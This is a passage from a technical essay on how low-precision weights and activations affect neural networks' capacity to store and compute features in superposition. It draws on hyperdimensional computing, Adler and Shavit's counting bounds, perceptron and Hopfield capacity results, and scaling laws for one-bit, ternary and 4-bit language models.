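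Badly chosen levels can waste bits. The uniform rule described earlier sets its step size by the largest activation. In a layer of a few thousand neurons, the largest sum is typically about 3.7 standard deviations. At 2 bits, the rule therefore rounds about 94% of the neurons to zero, and the readout needs roughly three times as many neurons as it would with exact sums. Keeping only the signs would work better and use half the bits. At 4 bits, the readout needs only about 2% more neurons under the uniform rule than with exact sums.

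### Measurements from hyperdimensional computing

Researchers in hyperdimensional computing have tested these predictions, because their systems also add random vectors and then identify which ones went into the sum. In *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020) drew 1,000 random vectors, combined some of them, and retrieved the vectors most similar to the result. They repeated this at many widths to find the one at which 99% of the retrieved vectors were correct. For 15 combined vectors, they report the following.

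| Vectors | How the system combines them | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Signs (−1 or +1) | Exact whole-number sum | 470 |
| Real numbers from a bell curve | Exact sum | 510 |
| Real numbers between −1 and 1 | Sum clipped to −1 and 1 | 640 |
| Zeros and ones, half of each | Majority vote | 750 |
| Signs (−1 or +1) | Sign of the sum | 790 |
| Complex numbers of length one | Angle of the sum | 330 |
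| Mostly zeros, a few ones | Logical OR | 320 |

The two one-bit systems with dense vectors needed 1.60 and 1.68 times as many dimensions as exact sums of sign vectors, slightly more than the predicted 1.57. These two systems are mathematically the same code written with different symbols, so the 5% gap between them roughly indicates the measurement error. Exact sums of sign vectors, which have one-bit weights, needed slightly fewer dimensions than exact sums of real-valued vectors.

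The clipped system shows the effect of poorly chosen levels. A sum of 15 such numbers has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so clipping sets about two-thirds of the entries to −1 or 1. The correlation rule predicts a factor of 1.29 for this clipping, and the measured factor relative to the other real-valued code is 1.25. Real-valued activations can therefore lose much of what one-bit activations lose.

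The complex code's 330 dimensions would take about 660 real-valued neurons to represent in a network with the usual weighted-sum readout. Each dimension is an angle that stands for a point on a circle, and that point takes two ordinary coordinates to represent. Schlegel and colleagues note that rounding the angles to two opposite values turns this system into a binary one.

Frady and colleagues measured capacity in bits instead. In their setup, a network receives a sequence of symbols, adds a vector for each one to its activations, and marks each symbol's position by transforming the vector. The readout then picks the best-matching symbol at each position. With an alphabet of 27 symbols, the most information they could retrieve was nearly 0.4 bits per neuron, rising to a little over 0.5 with larger alphabets. At these maxima, the network holds so many symbols that a substantial share are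 read out incorrectly. The example above allows few errors and stores 271 bits in 1,800 neurons, or about 0.15 bits per neuron. With one-bit activations, this falls to about 0.1.

Even the highest of these figures applies to exact sums, which have many more states than the readout can use. When Frady and colleagues added just two sign vectors, each neuron carried 1.5 bits of entropy, but retrieval recovered only about 0.5 bits per neuron. They also trained the encoding and decoding weights of a 1,000-neuron network by gradient descent, and it did no better than random codes. Random codes are therefore a reasonable guide to trained ones, at least when symbols are equally likely and unrelated. But features in language models often occur together, and training might exploit this.

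### Rounding after every addition

So far, each neuron has added up all the features exactly before rounding once. Rounding after each addition does much more damage. Schmuck, Benini and Rahimi (2018) faced this problem in *Hardware Optimizations of Dense Binary Hyperdimensional Computing*, while designing a chip to recognize hand gestures from electrical signals in the arm. A majority vote over many vectors normally requires a running count for each of the 10,000 entries. They found that a 5-bit counter that stops at its upper and lower limits matched an exact majority vote. The output was still one bit per entry, so this result concerns the precision of the running count, not of the final activations.

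They also tried a method that stores only one bit throughout, in which the second vector can overwrite a random half of the entries, the third a random third, and so on. The exact vote could hold about 60 to 70 vectors before one became indistinguishable from a random vector, while the one-bit method could hold 10 to 15.

The gap arises because, after k vectors are combined, each has determined about 1/k of the entries. Its overlap with the result is therefore 1/k, instead of the √(2/(πk)) obtained by rounding once at the end, so the required width grows with k² instead of k. With 20 active features, the method needs about 13 times as many neurons as rounding once.

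Frady and colleagues studied a similar case, a network that clips each neuron to a limited range of whole numbers after every new symbol. It retrieved the most information per bit of storage at 4 to 6 bits per neuron, whereas one-bit neurons use the fewest bits in total in the table of multipliers above. The results probably differ because repeated clipping erases older symbols, and a wider range delays this. A layer that computes the whole sum at high precision and then rounds it can therefore use fewer bits than one that keeps a running total in low precision.

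### Sparse on-off codes

The last row of the measurements is an exception to the pattern. Sparse vectors combined by logical OR also produce one-bit activations, but they needed only 320 dimensions, fewer than exact sums of sign vectors needed. This code is close to Am8ryllis's proposal, except that it has no negative weights.

The feature directions are the sparse patterns of zeros and ones from the previous section, and a neuron turns on if any of its features is active, so an active feature has all of its neurons on. The readout counts how many of a feature's neurons are on and reports the feature only if all of them are. It falsely detects an absent feature when other features turn on all of that feature's neurons. In the experiment, each vector had about 18 ones, and 15 vectors together turned on about 58% of the entries. The chance that all 18 of an absent vector's entries were on was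 therefore about 0.58¹⁸, or 1 in 18,000. Computer scientists call this data structure a Bloom filter, and Kleyko and colleagues point out that it is a special case of hyperdimensional computing.

For 100,000 features with 20 active, about 600 on-off neurons are enough if each feature uses 20 of them. About half the neurons are on for a typical input, so the chance that all 20 of an absent feature's neurons are on, making it seem present, is roughly 0.49²⁰. That gives about 0.1 false detections per input, the same as in the earlier example, but uses a third of the neurons that exact sums of sign vectors required. The width is little more than twice the counting limit of 272.

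Rounding helps this readout. With exact sums, a neuron shared by three active features would count three times and could make up for another that was off, so the same threshold of 20 would produce thousands of false detections per input. The exact sums still contain all the information in the on-off activations, and a decoder could recover it by thresholding each neuron first.

The code has little margin for error. If noise might switch off one of a feature's 20 neurons, the readout has to accept a count of 19, and false detections rise to about 1.5 per input. If 40 features are active instead of 20, nearly three-quarters of the neurons are on and the readout detects about 260 absent features. A dense one-bit code with 2,840 neurons and the original threshold would miss about one of the 40 active features and produce only about 0.1 false detections. Schlegel and colleagues similarly found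 that their sparse codes went quickly from almost complete failure to almost perfect retrieval as the width increased.

### Strong features, weak features and magnitude

All these examples gave the active features equal strengths. With unequal strengths, one-bit activations can lose a feature altogether. Schmuck and colleagues describe a majority vote among three vectors in which two are identical, so the third has no effect on the result. In a neural network, one feature at strength 2 would erase another at strength 1 in the same way. The earlier overwriting method avoids this loss because each vector determines a fixed share of the entries, but its capacity is low.

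Signs also discard overall magnitude. Doubling the strength of every active feature doubles each neuron's sum but leaves its sign unchanged, so no readout can detect the difference. One-bit compressed sensing is the mathematical study of recovery from such data. Ordinary compressed sensing recovers a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a smaller number of weighted sums. The one-bit version has only the signs of those sums, so without additional information it can recover the strengths only relative to one another.

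Giving the neurons different thresholds restores the missing scale. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly between −T and T, and each neuron outputs +1 if its sum exceeds its threshold and −1 otherwise. A neuron with a larger sum is then more likely to output +1, and the average output is exactly proportional to the sum, as long as the sum stays within the range. The usual readout therefore recovers how strong each active feature is, as well as which features are active. Biases in an ordinary neural network could serve as the thresholds. However, with T = 16, which covers almost all sums of 20 signs, this method needs about 13 times as many neurons as using exact sums. The strengths matter less for features that are only present or absent.

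When many features are active, a strong feature weakens the signal from the others without erasing it. Suppose 20 features have strength 1 and one more has strength s. A weak feature can change a neuron's sign only if the other weak features cancel most of the strong one's contribution, which multiplies the weak feature's one-bit signal by exp(−s²/40). The table gives the number of neurons needed to read the weak features, as a multiple of the 1,800 needed with exact sums and no strong feature.

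| Strength of the strong feature | Exact sums, simple readout | Exact sums after subtraction | One-bit, simple readout | One-bit after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (absent) | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 233 | 12 |

"Subtraction" means the decoder identifies the strong feature first, removes its expected effect from every neuron, and then reads the weak features from what remains. With exact sums, this removes the strong feature's interference entirely. With one-bit activations and s = 10, all but about one neuron in 80 take the strong feature's sign, and only those exceptions carry much information about the weak features. Subtraction makes the exceptions stand out and reduces the required width about twentyfold, but it can't restore the information lost in the other neurons.

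### When a stronger decoder helps

Matching pursuit, a standard algorithm in compressed sensing, finds the feature that best matches the activations, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. Other algorithms revise all the estimated strengths together and keep only the largest. According to Garg and colleagues, classical results guarantee that nonlinear decoders can recover k active features from exact sums with a width that grows only as k log(F/k). With suitable directions, this width is enough for every set of k features, whereas a single linear readout needs nearly k².

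As Vompa notes, these guarantees also tolerate small errors in the activations, and the error in the recovered strengths grows in proportion. Rounding to 4 or 8 bits with suitable levels keeps the errors small enough, but rounding to signs produces errors as large as the activations themselves, so a decoder has to model the rounding explicitly.

Vompa compared decoders inside sparse autoencoders trained on two models at ordinary precision. Each autoencoder used at most 32 directions per activation vector. Vompa measured how much the model's prediction error rose when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. In the language model Qwen3-4B, a standard one-step decoder raised the error by 0.100, while matching pursuit with 32 steps raised it by 0.041. An iterative decoder that revised all the directions' strengths together did no better than the one-step decoder at 4 steps, and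 worse at 8 or 16. In the image model CLIP, both iterative methods roughly halved the increase in error compared with the one-step decoder.

Vompa attributes the difference to the strengths of the features. The language model's activations contained a few very large values, which matching pursuit removes before looking for weaker features, while the image model's feature strengths were more even. One-bit rounding would do the most harm when a few values are very large, because the weak features beside them affect the signs least.

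## How many weight bits it takes to compute with shared neurons

The layers discussed so far only had to store features. Random weights can do this because random directions usually overlap very little. Computing new features takes more information, because the weights have to specify which old features go into each new one. If each of F new features combines two old ones, this takes roughly F log₂ F bits. A network can store those bits in many one-bit weights or in fewer 16-bit weights. A low-precision network may therefore need to be wider, but it can still compute in superposition.

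### Six ANDs on four neurons

Suppose a layer receives 12 on-off features and must compute six new ones. Each new feature is the AND of two inputs, such as "French and about cooking", and each input is used in only one AND. Four neurons are enough if at most two inputs are active at a time.

Four neurons form six pairs, so each AND can have its own pair. "French and about cooking" might use neurons 1 and 2, and "medical and a question" neurons 1 and 3. Both inputs of an AND have weight 1 on its two neurons and weight 0 on the others. Each neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it turns on only if at least two of its inputs are active. The readout for an AND averages the outputs of its two neurons and is true if the average is above 0.75.

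If "French" and "about cooking" are active, neurons 1 and 2 turn on and their AND outputs 1. The four ANDs that share one of these neurons output 0.5, and the last one outputs 0. If "French" and "medical" are active instead, only neuron 1 turns on, so no AND outputs more than 0.5. The layer is correct whenever at most two inputs are active, using only the weights 0 and 1.

A third active input can make the readout wrong. If "French" and "medical" appear together with an input that uses neurons 2 and 3, the first three neurons all turn on, and the readout returns true for three ANDs that are false.

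### Counting the possible tasks

This scheme is a small version of one that Adler and Shavit (2024) developed for large numbers of ANDs in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They also proved a minimum number of weight bits for any such scheme by counting the tasks a network might have to perform.

There are about 7.5 million ways to sort 12 inputs into six labeled pairs. Suppose one network design has to handle all of them by changing only its weights. Identical weights give identical outputs, so each pairing needs its own weight setting, and 7.5 million settings require at least 23 bits. The example has 48 one-bit weights, which is more than this minimum.

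For the general result, Adler and Shavit fix F pairs of inputs and count only the orders in which the network might have to list the resulting ANDs. Order matters because later layers look for each new feature in a particular place. There are F! orders, so almost all of them need at least

log₂(F!) ≈ F log₂ F − 1.44F

bits of weights. For a million ANDs, this comes to 18.5 million bits. The proof makes no assumptions about the activation function or the way the neurons are connected. The same count also applies to a layer that computes nothing new and only moves F features to new positions.

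If the order doesn't matter, the network still has to contain the right set of pairs. Specifying a million pairs from 10,000 inputs takes about 7.1 million bits.

Real networks make mistakes, so two tasks that differ on only a few inputs could share the same weights. Adler and Shavit therefore consider only tasks that differ substantially. They test each AND once, with only its two inputs active, and allow the network to be wrong on a fraction ε of these tests. They then select orders that differ from one another on more than a fraction 2ε of the tests, like the codewords of an error-correcting code. The network's outputs are always closer to the intended order than to any other selected order, so each selected order still needs its own weights. The selection can contain at least ((1 − 2ε)F)! orders. With errors on 10% of the tests, the requirement for a million ANDs falls only from 18.5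 million bits to 14.5 million.

The choice of test inputs matters. With a million ANDs among 10,000 inputs, a random pair of active inputs makes an AND true only about 2% of the time, so a network with no information about the task could report every AND as false and be right on about 98% of such pairs.

### From total bits to width

A network with L square layers of width d has about Ld² weights. At b bits each, they must hold the whole description:

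L × d² × b ≥ log₂(F!)

For a fixed number of layers, the minimum width is therefore proportional to 1/√b. The table gives this minimum for a million ANDs and two layers.

| Bits per weight | Minimum width from counting |
|---|---|
| 16 | 760 |
| 8 | 1,075 |
| 4 | 1,520 |
| 1.58 (ternary) | 2,415 |
| 1 | 3,040 |

A network that gave each AND its own neuron would need a million neurons. Even so, computing uses up neurons much faster than storing does. Doubling the width of a layer squares the number of directions that fit at a fixed overlap, but only about quadruples the number of ANDs possible under the counting argument.

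Reducing weights from 16 bits to one can raise the minimum width by at most a factor of four, because a network four times as wide has 16 times as many weights and so the same total number of bits. The increase reaches a factor of four only if the 16-bit network was using all its bits. If its task could be described in four bits per weight, the minimum width would only double. The next section covers measurements of how many bits trained language models store per weight.

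These figures are lower limits. A network with that many bits may still be unable to do the computation, so showing that low-bit computation is possible also requires an explicit construction.

### A construction with compressed inputs

In the four-neuron example, each input arrived separately. Adler and Shavit's full construction starts with inputs that are themselves in superposition and leaves its outputs in superposition for the next layer. For inputs that each appear in only a few ANDs, it works as follows:

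1. Each input feature has a random pattern of zeros and ones over the d neurons. The incoming activation vector is the sum of the patterns of the active features.
2. The network unpacks the inputs by averaging the neurons in each feature's pattern. An active feature gives 1. An absent feature gives a small value, because sparse patterns share few neurons.
3. Each AND has its own random pattern, called an output channel. The network sends both of the AND's inputs to the neurons in that channel.
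4. Each neuron subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. If both inputs are active, the whole channel turns on.
5. The network averages the neurons in each channel, which dilutes the effect of neurons that turned on because of other channels.
6. It writes each true AND into a new random pattern of zeros and ones. A threshold then sets every neuron to exactly 0 or 1.

The network can unpack a million features without a million neurons. There is no ReLU between steps 2 and 3, so their matrices can be multiplied in advance into a single d × d matrix. Step 5 and the writing in step 6 can be combined in the same way. The running network therefore never contains the list of unpacked features. Because the final threshold removes all remaining noise, any number of these computations can follow one another without errors building up.

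An input that appears in many ANDs (more than about 32 when there are a million ANDs) would turn on too many channels. Adler and Shavit give each such input its own fixed random pattern, and detect an AND of two such inputs on the neurons where their patterns overlap. ANDs that combine a common input with a rare one need a mixture of the two methods.

The required width grows as √F log F, which is within a factor of √(log F) of the lower bound. For a million ANDs that factor is about 4.5, but both formulas leave out constants that could matter more in practice.

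The weights need few bits because each entry of the combined matrices is a small whole number times a shared scale factor. The whole numbers average 1. About 37% are 0, 37% are 1, 18% are 2, and 8% are larger. If a 0 takes one bit, a 1 takes two bits, and so on, the average is two bits per weight, but the computer has to decode the weights before using them. With a fixed number of bits per weight, four are enough for a matrix of 100 million weights, where the largest whole number is likely to be about 11.

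Like Am8ryllis's proposal on LessWrong, this design uses few-bit weights and neurons that are on or off between stages, but only about a third of its weights are zero. It doesn't prove that strictly one-bit weights would work as well.

### Similar codes in trained networks

Gradient descent can find codes of this type. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas and classified each weight as positive, negative or zero. The inputs of an AND often had positive weights on the same set of neurons, far more often than chance would produce. The researchers could reconstruct some networks' formulas from these patterns. Accuracy broke down when the formulas became too large for the codes to fit.

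A network might not work after rounding even if its logic can be read from the signs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, came closer to testing whether it would. They trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs, about two of which were active at a time. After training, each input had weights of about 0.34 on five to seven neurons and about −0.02 on the rest.

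They then replaced the large weights with one value and the small ones with another, and used a readout calculated from these two-valued weights. The loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, or 1.06 times with a readout trained to fit the two-valued weights. For comparison, computing 50 of the inputs perfectly and ignoring the other 50 gave 28 times the loss. One-bit input weights were therefore nearly sufficient, but the readout kept its full precision in both cases.

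Neurons that served more inputs had smaller weights, so some of the lost precision had been compensating for crowding. A separate scale factor for each neuron might restore part of that compensation. The result also depended on the training objective. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors very heavily. With the usual squared error, the network learned only half the functions.

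### What the bound leaves open

Adler and Shavit's lower bound applies to a network design that must be able to perform any task in a large family, and a particular task can need a much smaller network. Shi and colleagues describe a construction that makes every pairwise AND of its inputs readable with a width that grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs, which is far less than the square root of the number of ANDs. The network can be this narrow because "all pairs" takes much less information to describe than an arbitrary list of a million pairs.

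For the same reason, the bound doesn't directly limit how far engineers can compress one trained language model, which computes a single function. Adler and Shavit suggest counting the functions that a model could learn from different training texts. If every sufficiently different shuffling of a text with r words led to a different function, which they don't prove, the weights would need on the order of r log r bits.

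The construction requires very sparse inputs. The basic version allows only two active features. To handle k active features, Adler and Shavit make many copies of the network and divide the inputs among them at random, so that every pair of active features appears alone in at least one copy. This multiplies the width by about k2ᵏ times the logarithm of the number of inputs. With 20 active features, k2ᵏ alone is about 21 million, which would remove any benefit from sharing neurons. This is the increase in width for one exact method, and other methods may need less.

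Growth formulas can also be misleading at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that another all-pairs construction needs a width proportional to the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. This power grows slowly, but for a million inputs it is already about 25 billion.

### From ANDs to whole circuits

The counting argument also applies to units larger than ANDs. Suppose a large network with L layers of width d must contain T small networks, or circuits, each with L layers of width w. At most k circuits are active on any input. If the circuits are unrelated, describing them all takes TLw² weights, while the large network has only Ld². At equal precision, T can therefore be at most (d/w)².

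By this count, a network 10,000 neurons wide could contain up to a million circuits of width 10, or 10 million circuit neurons in each layer. The limit depends on total bits, so if each circuit weight carries four bits of information and the large network has one-bit weights, at most 250,000 circuits fit.

Interference lowers the number further. A construction published in 2024 appeared to come close to the counting limit, but it underestimated how errors grow over several layers. An active circuit disturbs inactive circuits that share its neurons. In the next layer, the weights of those inactive circuits carry the disturbance back to the active one. All T circuits can contribute, because their weights remain in place even when they are inactive. Unless the network suppresses the error, each layer multiplies it by about √(Tw/d), which is more than 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons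 in total than the large network.

A corrected version from 2025 gives each circuit neuron several copies and arranges them so that two circuits overlap very little. A ReLU also switches off every neuron that serves only inactive circuits, so noise can pass only through the neurons of active ones. The typical error in an active circuit at layer ℓ, compared with a signal of about 1, is then roughly

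√((ℓ − 1)kT) × w/d

When a network of width 10,000 holds 10,000 circuits of width 10 and two are active, the error is about 0.14 at the second layer and 0.42 at the tenth. With a million circuits, which is the counting limit, the error would already be 1.4 at the second layer, enough to drown out the signal. The number of circuits that fit still grows with the number of weights, as the 2024 version concluded, but only a fraction of the counting limit is usable.

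The design also requires inactive circuits to stay off despite small disturbances, about 0.04 in this example. Rounding the weights would add errors that would have to fit within the same tolerance. The dependence on k is much milder than in Adler and Shavit's construction. For a fixed typical error, the width grows with √k, and even protecting against the worst cases only requires it to grow in proportion to k, ignoring logarithmic factors. Computing in superposition can therefore avoid the exponential dependence on k, at least where approximate answers are enough.

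### Patterns stored by perceptrons and Hopfield networks

Exact figures exist for how much capacity two older models, the perceptron and the Hopfield network, lose when their weights are limited to one bit. A perceptron is a single neuron that outputs +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. Its capacity is the largest number of randomly labeled random patterns, per weight, that some choice of weights can classify correctly. A Hopfield network is a memory in which every neuron connects to every other, and it can recover a stored pattern from a damaged version. Its capacity is the number of patterns it can store per neuron.

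| Model | Full-precision weights | One-bit weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, weights of either sign | 2 | 0.833 | 2.4 |
| Perceptron, no negative weights | 1 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Hopfield network | 0.138 | 0.10 | 1.4 |

*Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) gives the perceptron figures. Each label is one bit, so N one-bit weights can store at most N labels, and weights of −1 and +1 reach 83% of that limit. *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* extends the count to weights with more levels. A weight with four levels carries two bits, so it can store at most two labels. More levels cannot raise this limit, because even real-valued weights store only two labels each. A perceptron with 16-bit weights therefore leaves most of its bits unused, and a one-bit perceptron needs 2.4 times as many inputs to match it, rather than 16 times.

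Mathematicians have proved the real-valued capacity of 2, but the binary capacity has been harder to settle. Krauth and Mézard predicted 0.833 in 1989 using the replica method, a statistical physics calculation that isn't a proof. Ding and Sun showed in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) that binary weights can reach this capacity, and Huang showed in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) that they can't exceed it. Both results depended on conditions supported only by ordinary numerical calculations. Altschuler and Tikhomirov's *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) gave the best upper limit without such a condition, 0.847.

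Nakajima (2025), in *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron*, replaced one numerically checked step with an analytic proof. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, then presented a computer-assisted verification of the remaining conditions, using interval arithmetic to put guaranteed limits on every rounding error. If the verification holds up, it completes the proof that the capacity is about 0.833.

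The Hopfield figures have weaker support because they come from the replica method, and in the 1990s the best proved lower limits were still at least 50% off the expected full-precision value, according to *Comment on "Capacity of the Hopfield model"*. In the full-precision network, each weight is the sum of one contribution from every stored pattern, and the one-bit version keeps only the sign of that sum. This is post-training rounding, whereas the perceptron figures assume the best possible weights at each precision. The Hopfield network loses less capacity to rounding partly because its simple storage rule makes poor use of precise weights.

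*Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise* (2025) gives a slightly larger loss, a factor of 2/π, which would put the one-bit capacity at 0.088. The same factor appeared when neurons kept only the signs of their activations. The replica figure of 0.10 is probably higher because repeated updates during recall amplify interference between patterns more than they amplify the fixed rounding errors.

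A Hopfield network needs only a few bits per weight to reach almost its full-precision capacity. *Analysis of the Hopfield Model with Discrete Coupling* (2020) reports a capacity of 0.135 patterns per neuron for three-bit weights with well-chosen levels, compared with 0.138 at full precision, so a three-bit network needs only about 2% more neurons to store the same number of patterns. Eight bits bring the capacity almost to 0.138 if the range of allowed values is well chosen. If the range is too narrow, the capacity stays below 0.138 however many bits each weight has.

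## Whether low-bit language models need more neurons

A one-bit perceptron needs 2.4 times as many weights as a full-precision one to store the same patterns. In studies from 2025 and 2026, language models with one-bit weights needed a similar increase, two to three times as many weights, to predict text as well as full-precision models. If the number of layers stays fixed, each layer has to be about 1.5 to 1.8 times as wide. If the activations are also stored in one bit, the model has to be much larger still.

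In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) compared three language models whose weights each take up about 7.8 gigabytes of memory. One has 4 billion 16-bit weights, another has 12 billion 4-bit weights and the third has 31 billion 1-bit weights. All three keep high-precision activations. Both low-bit models beat the 16-bit model on all 12 benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the 16-bit, 4-bit and 1-bit models scored 33%, 51% and 52%. On the programming test HumanEval, they scored 13%, 15% and 18%.

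Eight times as many weights therefore more than made up for one-bit precision, although the larger models also took much more computation to train. Finding the size at which a one-bit model performs equally well takes a formula that relates size, precision and performance.

### Effective parameters

A scaling law predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added precision to such a law by treating a low-bit model as a smaller full-precision one:

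loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D^β + E

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−b/γ + n))

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and b is the number of bits per weight. N_eff is the effective parameter count, and the remaining symbols are constants fitted to experiments. Kumar and colleagues trained 465 models at 3 to 16 bits. Most had 30 to 220 million weights and were trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens.

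For weights they found γ = 2.67 and n = 0.30. At 4 bits the exponent is −4/2.67 + 0.30 = −1.2, and 1 − e^(−1.2) = 0.70. A model with a billion 4-bit weights should therefore reach the same loss as one with 700 million 16-bit weights. Matching a billion 16-bit weights takes 1/0.70 = 1.4 billion 4-bit ones, or layers √1.4 = 1.2 times as wide. (The simplified formula in the main text leaves out n, which would change 0.70 to 0.78.)

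The formula is unreliable below 3 bits, where Kumar and colleagues had no data. At one bit it gives 0.07, which would mean 15 times as many weights. Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025) measured the one-bit case directly in *Compression Scaling Laws*. They trained Llama-style language models on roughly 20 tokens per weight and fitted a separate multiplier for each bit-width instead of assuming a curve. The multiplier for one-bit weights was 0.466, so 2.1 times as many weights are enough.

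Fitting a separate multiplier for each format gives no way to predict the multiplier for a new format. Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) found in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* that the multiplier depends mainly on the average squared error from rounding numbers drawn from a bell curve. The same error determined how many extra neurons a layer needs when its activations are rounded. In models of 30 to 200 million weights, trained on 100 tokens per weight, a formula using this rule had less than half the fitting error of Kumar and colleagues' formula. The multipliers for different kinds of compression could also be multiplied together with little error, except at very low precision.

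Maskey and colleagues returned to a smooth curve but fitted it at lower precision and on larger models, with 0.8 to 3.9 billion weights and 8 to 50 billion tokens. Each block of 64 weights shares a 16-bit scale factor, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight, so a one-bit weight takes 1.25 bits in total. Their best method chooses the allowed values by clustering the weights instead of spacing the values evenly. With this method, γ is 3.32 and there is no offset n, so a one-bit weight counts for about 0.31 of a full-precision one. This implies that a one-bit model needs 3.2 times as many weights to match a full-precision model. With ternary weights on an evenly spaced grid, it needs about 2.5 times as many.

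### Ternary language models

Some ternary models appear to need no extra weights. In *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ternary model with 2 billion weights and 8-bit activations on 4 trillion tokens, and report that it performs about as well as leading full-precision models of similar size. Other developers trained those models with different data and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of precision, and better data or training could have made up for a loss in performance from ternary weights.

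Training methods make a large difference at this precision. *ParetoQ* (2025), from Meta, describes a 600-million-weight ternary model that is more accurate than the best earlier one, which had 3 billion. That fivefold gap is larger than the total estimated disadvantage of ternary weights, so a poor result from one ternary model is weak evidence of what ternary weights can do.

The Meta team compared models with weights of 1, 1.58, 2, 3 and 4 bits. According to a summary in *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), the models had 125 million to 8 billion weights, and the team got the best results by spending about 90% of the training budget at full precision before turning on rounding. Models with 3 or 4 bits then stayed close to the full-precision network they started from, but at 2 bits or fewer their internal representations changed drastically, so very low precision seems to require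 a new arrangement of those representations.

Ternary models may also need more training data. The same summary describes Spectra, a family of ternary models with 99 million to 3.9 billion weights, and reports that its developers later found that adding training data helped these models more than adding weights. A comparison at a fixed number of training tokens could therefore overstate how many extra weights a ternary model needs.

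### Low-bit activations

In *QuEST*, Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 30 to 800 million weights on 100 tokens per weight, rounding both weights and activations. The table compares their results with those of the two studies above. Each entry is the number of weights needed to match a 16-bit model, divided by the number in the 16-bit model. The figure in parentheses is the corresponding increase in width if the number of layers stays the same.

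| Bits | Weights only, Frantar and colleagues | Weights only, Maskey and colleagues | Weights and activations, Frantar and colleagues | Weights and activations, Panferov and colleagues (QuEST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 (1.04) | 1.4 (1.2) | 1.3 (1.2) | 1.4 (1.2) |
| 2 | 1.4 (1.2) | 2.0 (1.4) | 3.5 (1.9) | 6.3 (2.5) |
| 1.58 | – | 2.5 (1.6) | – | – |
| 1 | 2.1 (1.5) | 3.2 (1.8) | 15 (3.9) | 50 (7.1) |

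At 4 bits, rounding requires few extra weights, whether or not the activations are rounded too. At one bit, most of the increase comes from rounding the activations. The ratio of Frantar and colleagues' two one-bit results suggests that one-bit activations alone require about 7 times as many weights, or 2.6 times the width. For a single layer that only stores features, the earlier calculation gave a factor of 1.57. A language model rounds its activations at every layer, so errors can build up. Training is also harder, because the approximate gradients must pass through every rounding step.

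The one-bit results for weights and activations are the least certain in the table. They differ by a factor of more than three, and Frantar and colleagues note that their formula fits less well at one bit. The QuEST method also mixes the values of many neurons before rounding them, so an individual neuron in a one-bit QuEST model can take more than two values. A network whose neurons could only be on or off might do worse.

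Engineers have put the most effort into 4-bit training, because new chips can multiply 4-bit numbers directly. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained 375 models with 280 to 910 million weights on 12.8 to 35.8 billion tokens. Some used NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which small blocks of numbers share a scale factor. A 430-million-weight model reached a loss of 3.245 at 16 bits, and 3.275 with 4-bit weights and activations but 16-bit arithmetic for the gradients.

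Their formula splits this gap into two parts. One acts like removing 8% of the weights, which a slightly larger model would make up for. The other adds about 0.015 to the loss, regardless of the model's size or the amount of training text. Kim and colleagues attribute this second part to weights that never settle during training. In their example, a weight's ideal value is 0.25, but it must be rounded to a whole number. The best choice is 0, yet the training algorithm makes the rounded weight cycle through 1, 0, 0, 0. These values average 0.25, but the network uses only one of them at a time, so the average squared error is 3/16, three times what it would be if the weight stayed at 0.

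Because of the fixed part, no single multiplier holds at every model size. By Kim and colleagues' fitted constants, matching the 16-bit loss takes 1.20 times as many weights for the 430-million-weight model and 1.26 times as many for a 910-million-weight model trained on 30 billion tokens. For a large enough model, extra weights alone could not match the 16-bit loss. This is an extrapolation from small models, but leaving out the fixed part made predictions for the largest models in the experiments much worse. The fixed part also means that some of the measured increase in loss at low precision comes from the training process and not from a lack of capacity in the network.

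Real models usually get deeper as they get wider, so the widths in the table are only a guide. Kim and colleagues' largest model has 3.2 times as many weights as their smallest, the same ratio as in Maskey and colleagues' one-bit result. The larger model's layers are only 1.45 times as wide, but it has 18 blocks of layers instead of 12, so it has about 2.2 times as many neurons in total.

### How many bits a weight stores

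Reducing each weight from 16 bits to one removes 94% of the bits, but using two or three times as many weights compensates for the loss. Full-precision models must therefore leave most of their bits unused. Two kinds of experiment have measured how many bits these models use.

In the first kind, researchers train a model on facts whose information content they know. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used datasets that included biographies of invented people. Suppose each birth date combines one of 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, so that there are 67,200 possible dates and each carries about 16 bits of information. The model's loss on a person's birth date shows how many of those bits it has yet to learn, from 16 if it has learned nothing about the date to zero if it has memorized it. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits a model had learned about everyone, divided by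 its number of weights, and found a maximum of about 2 bits per weight.

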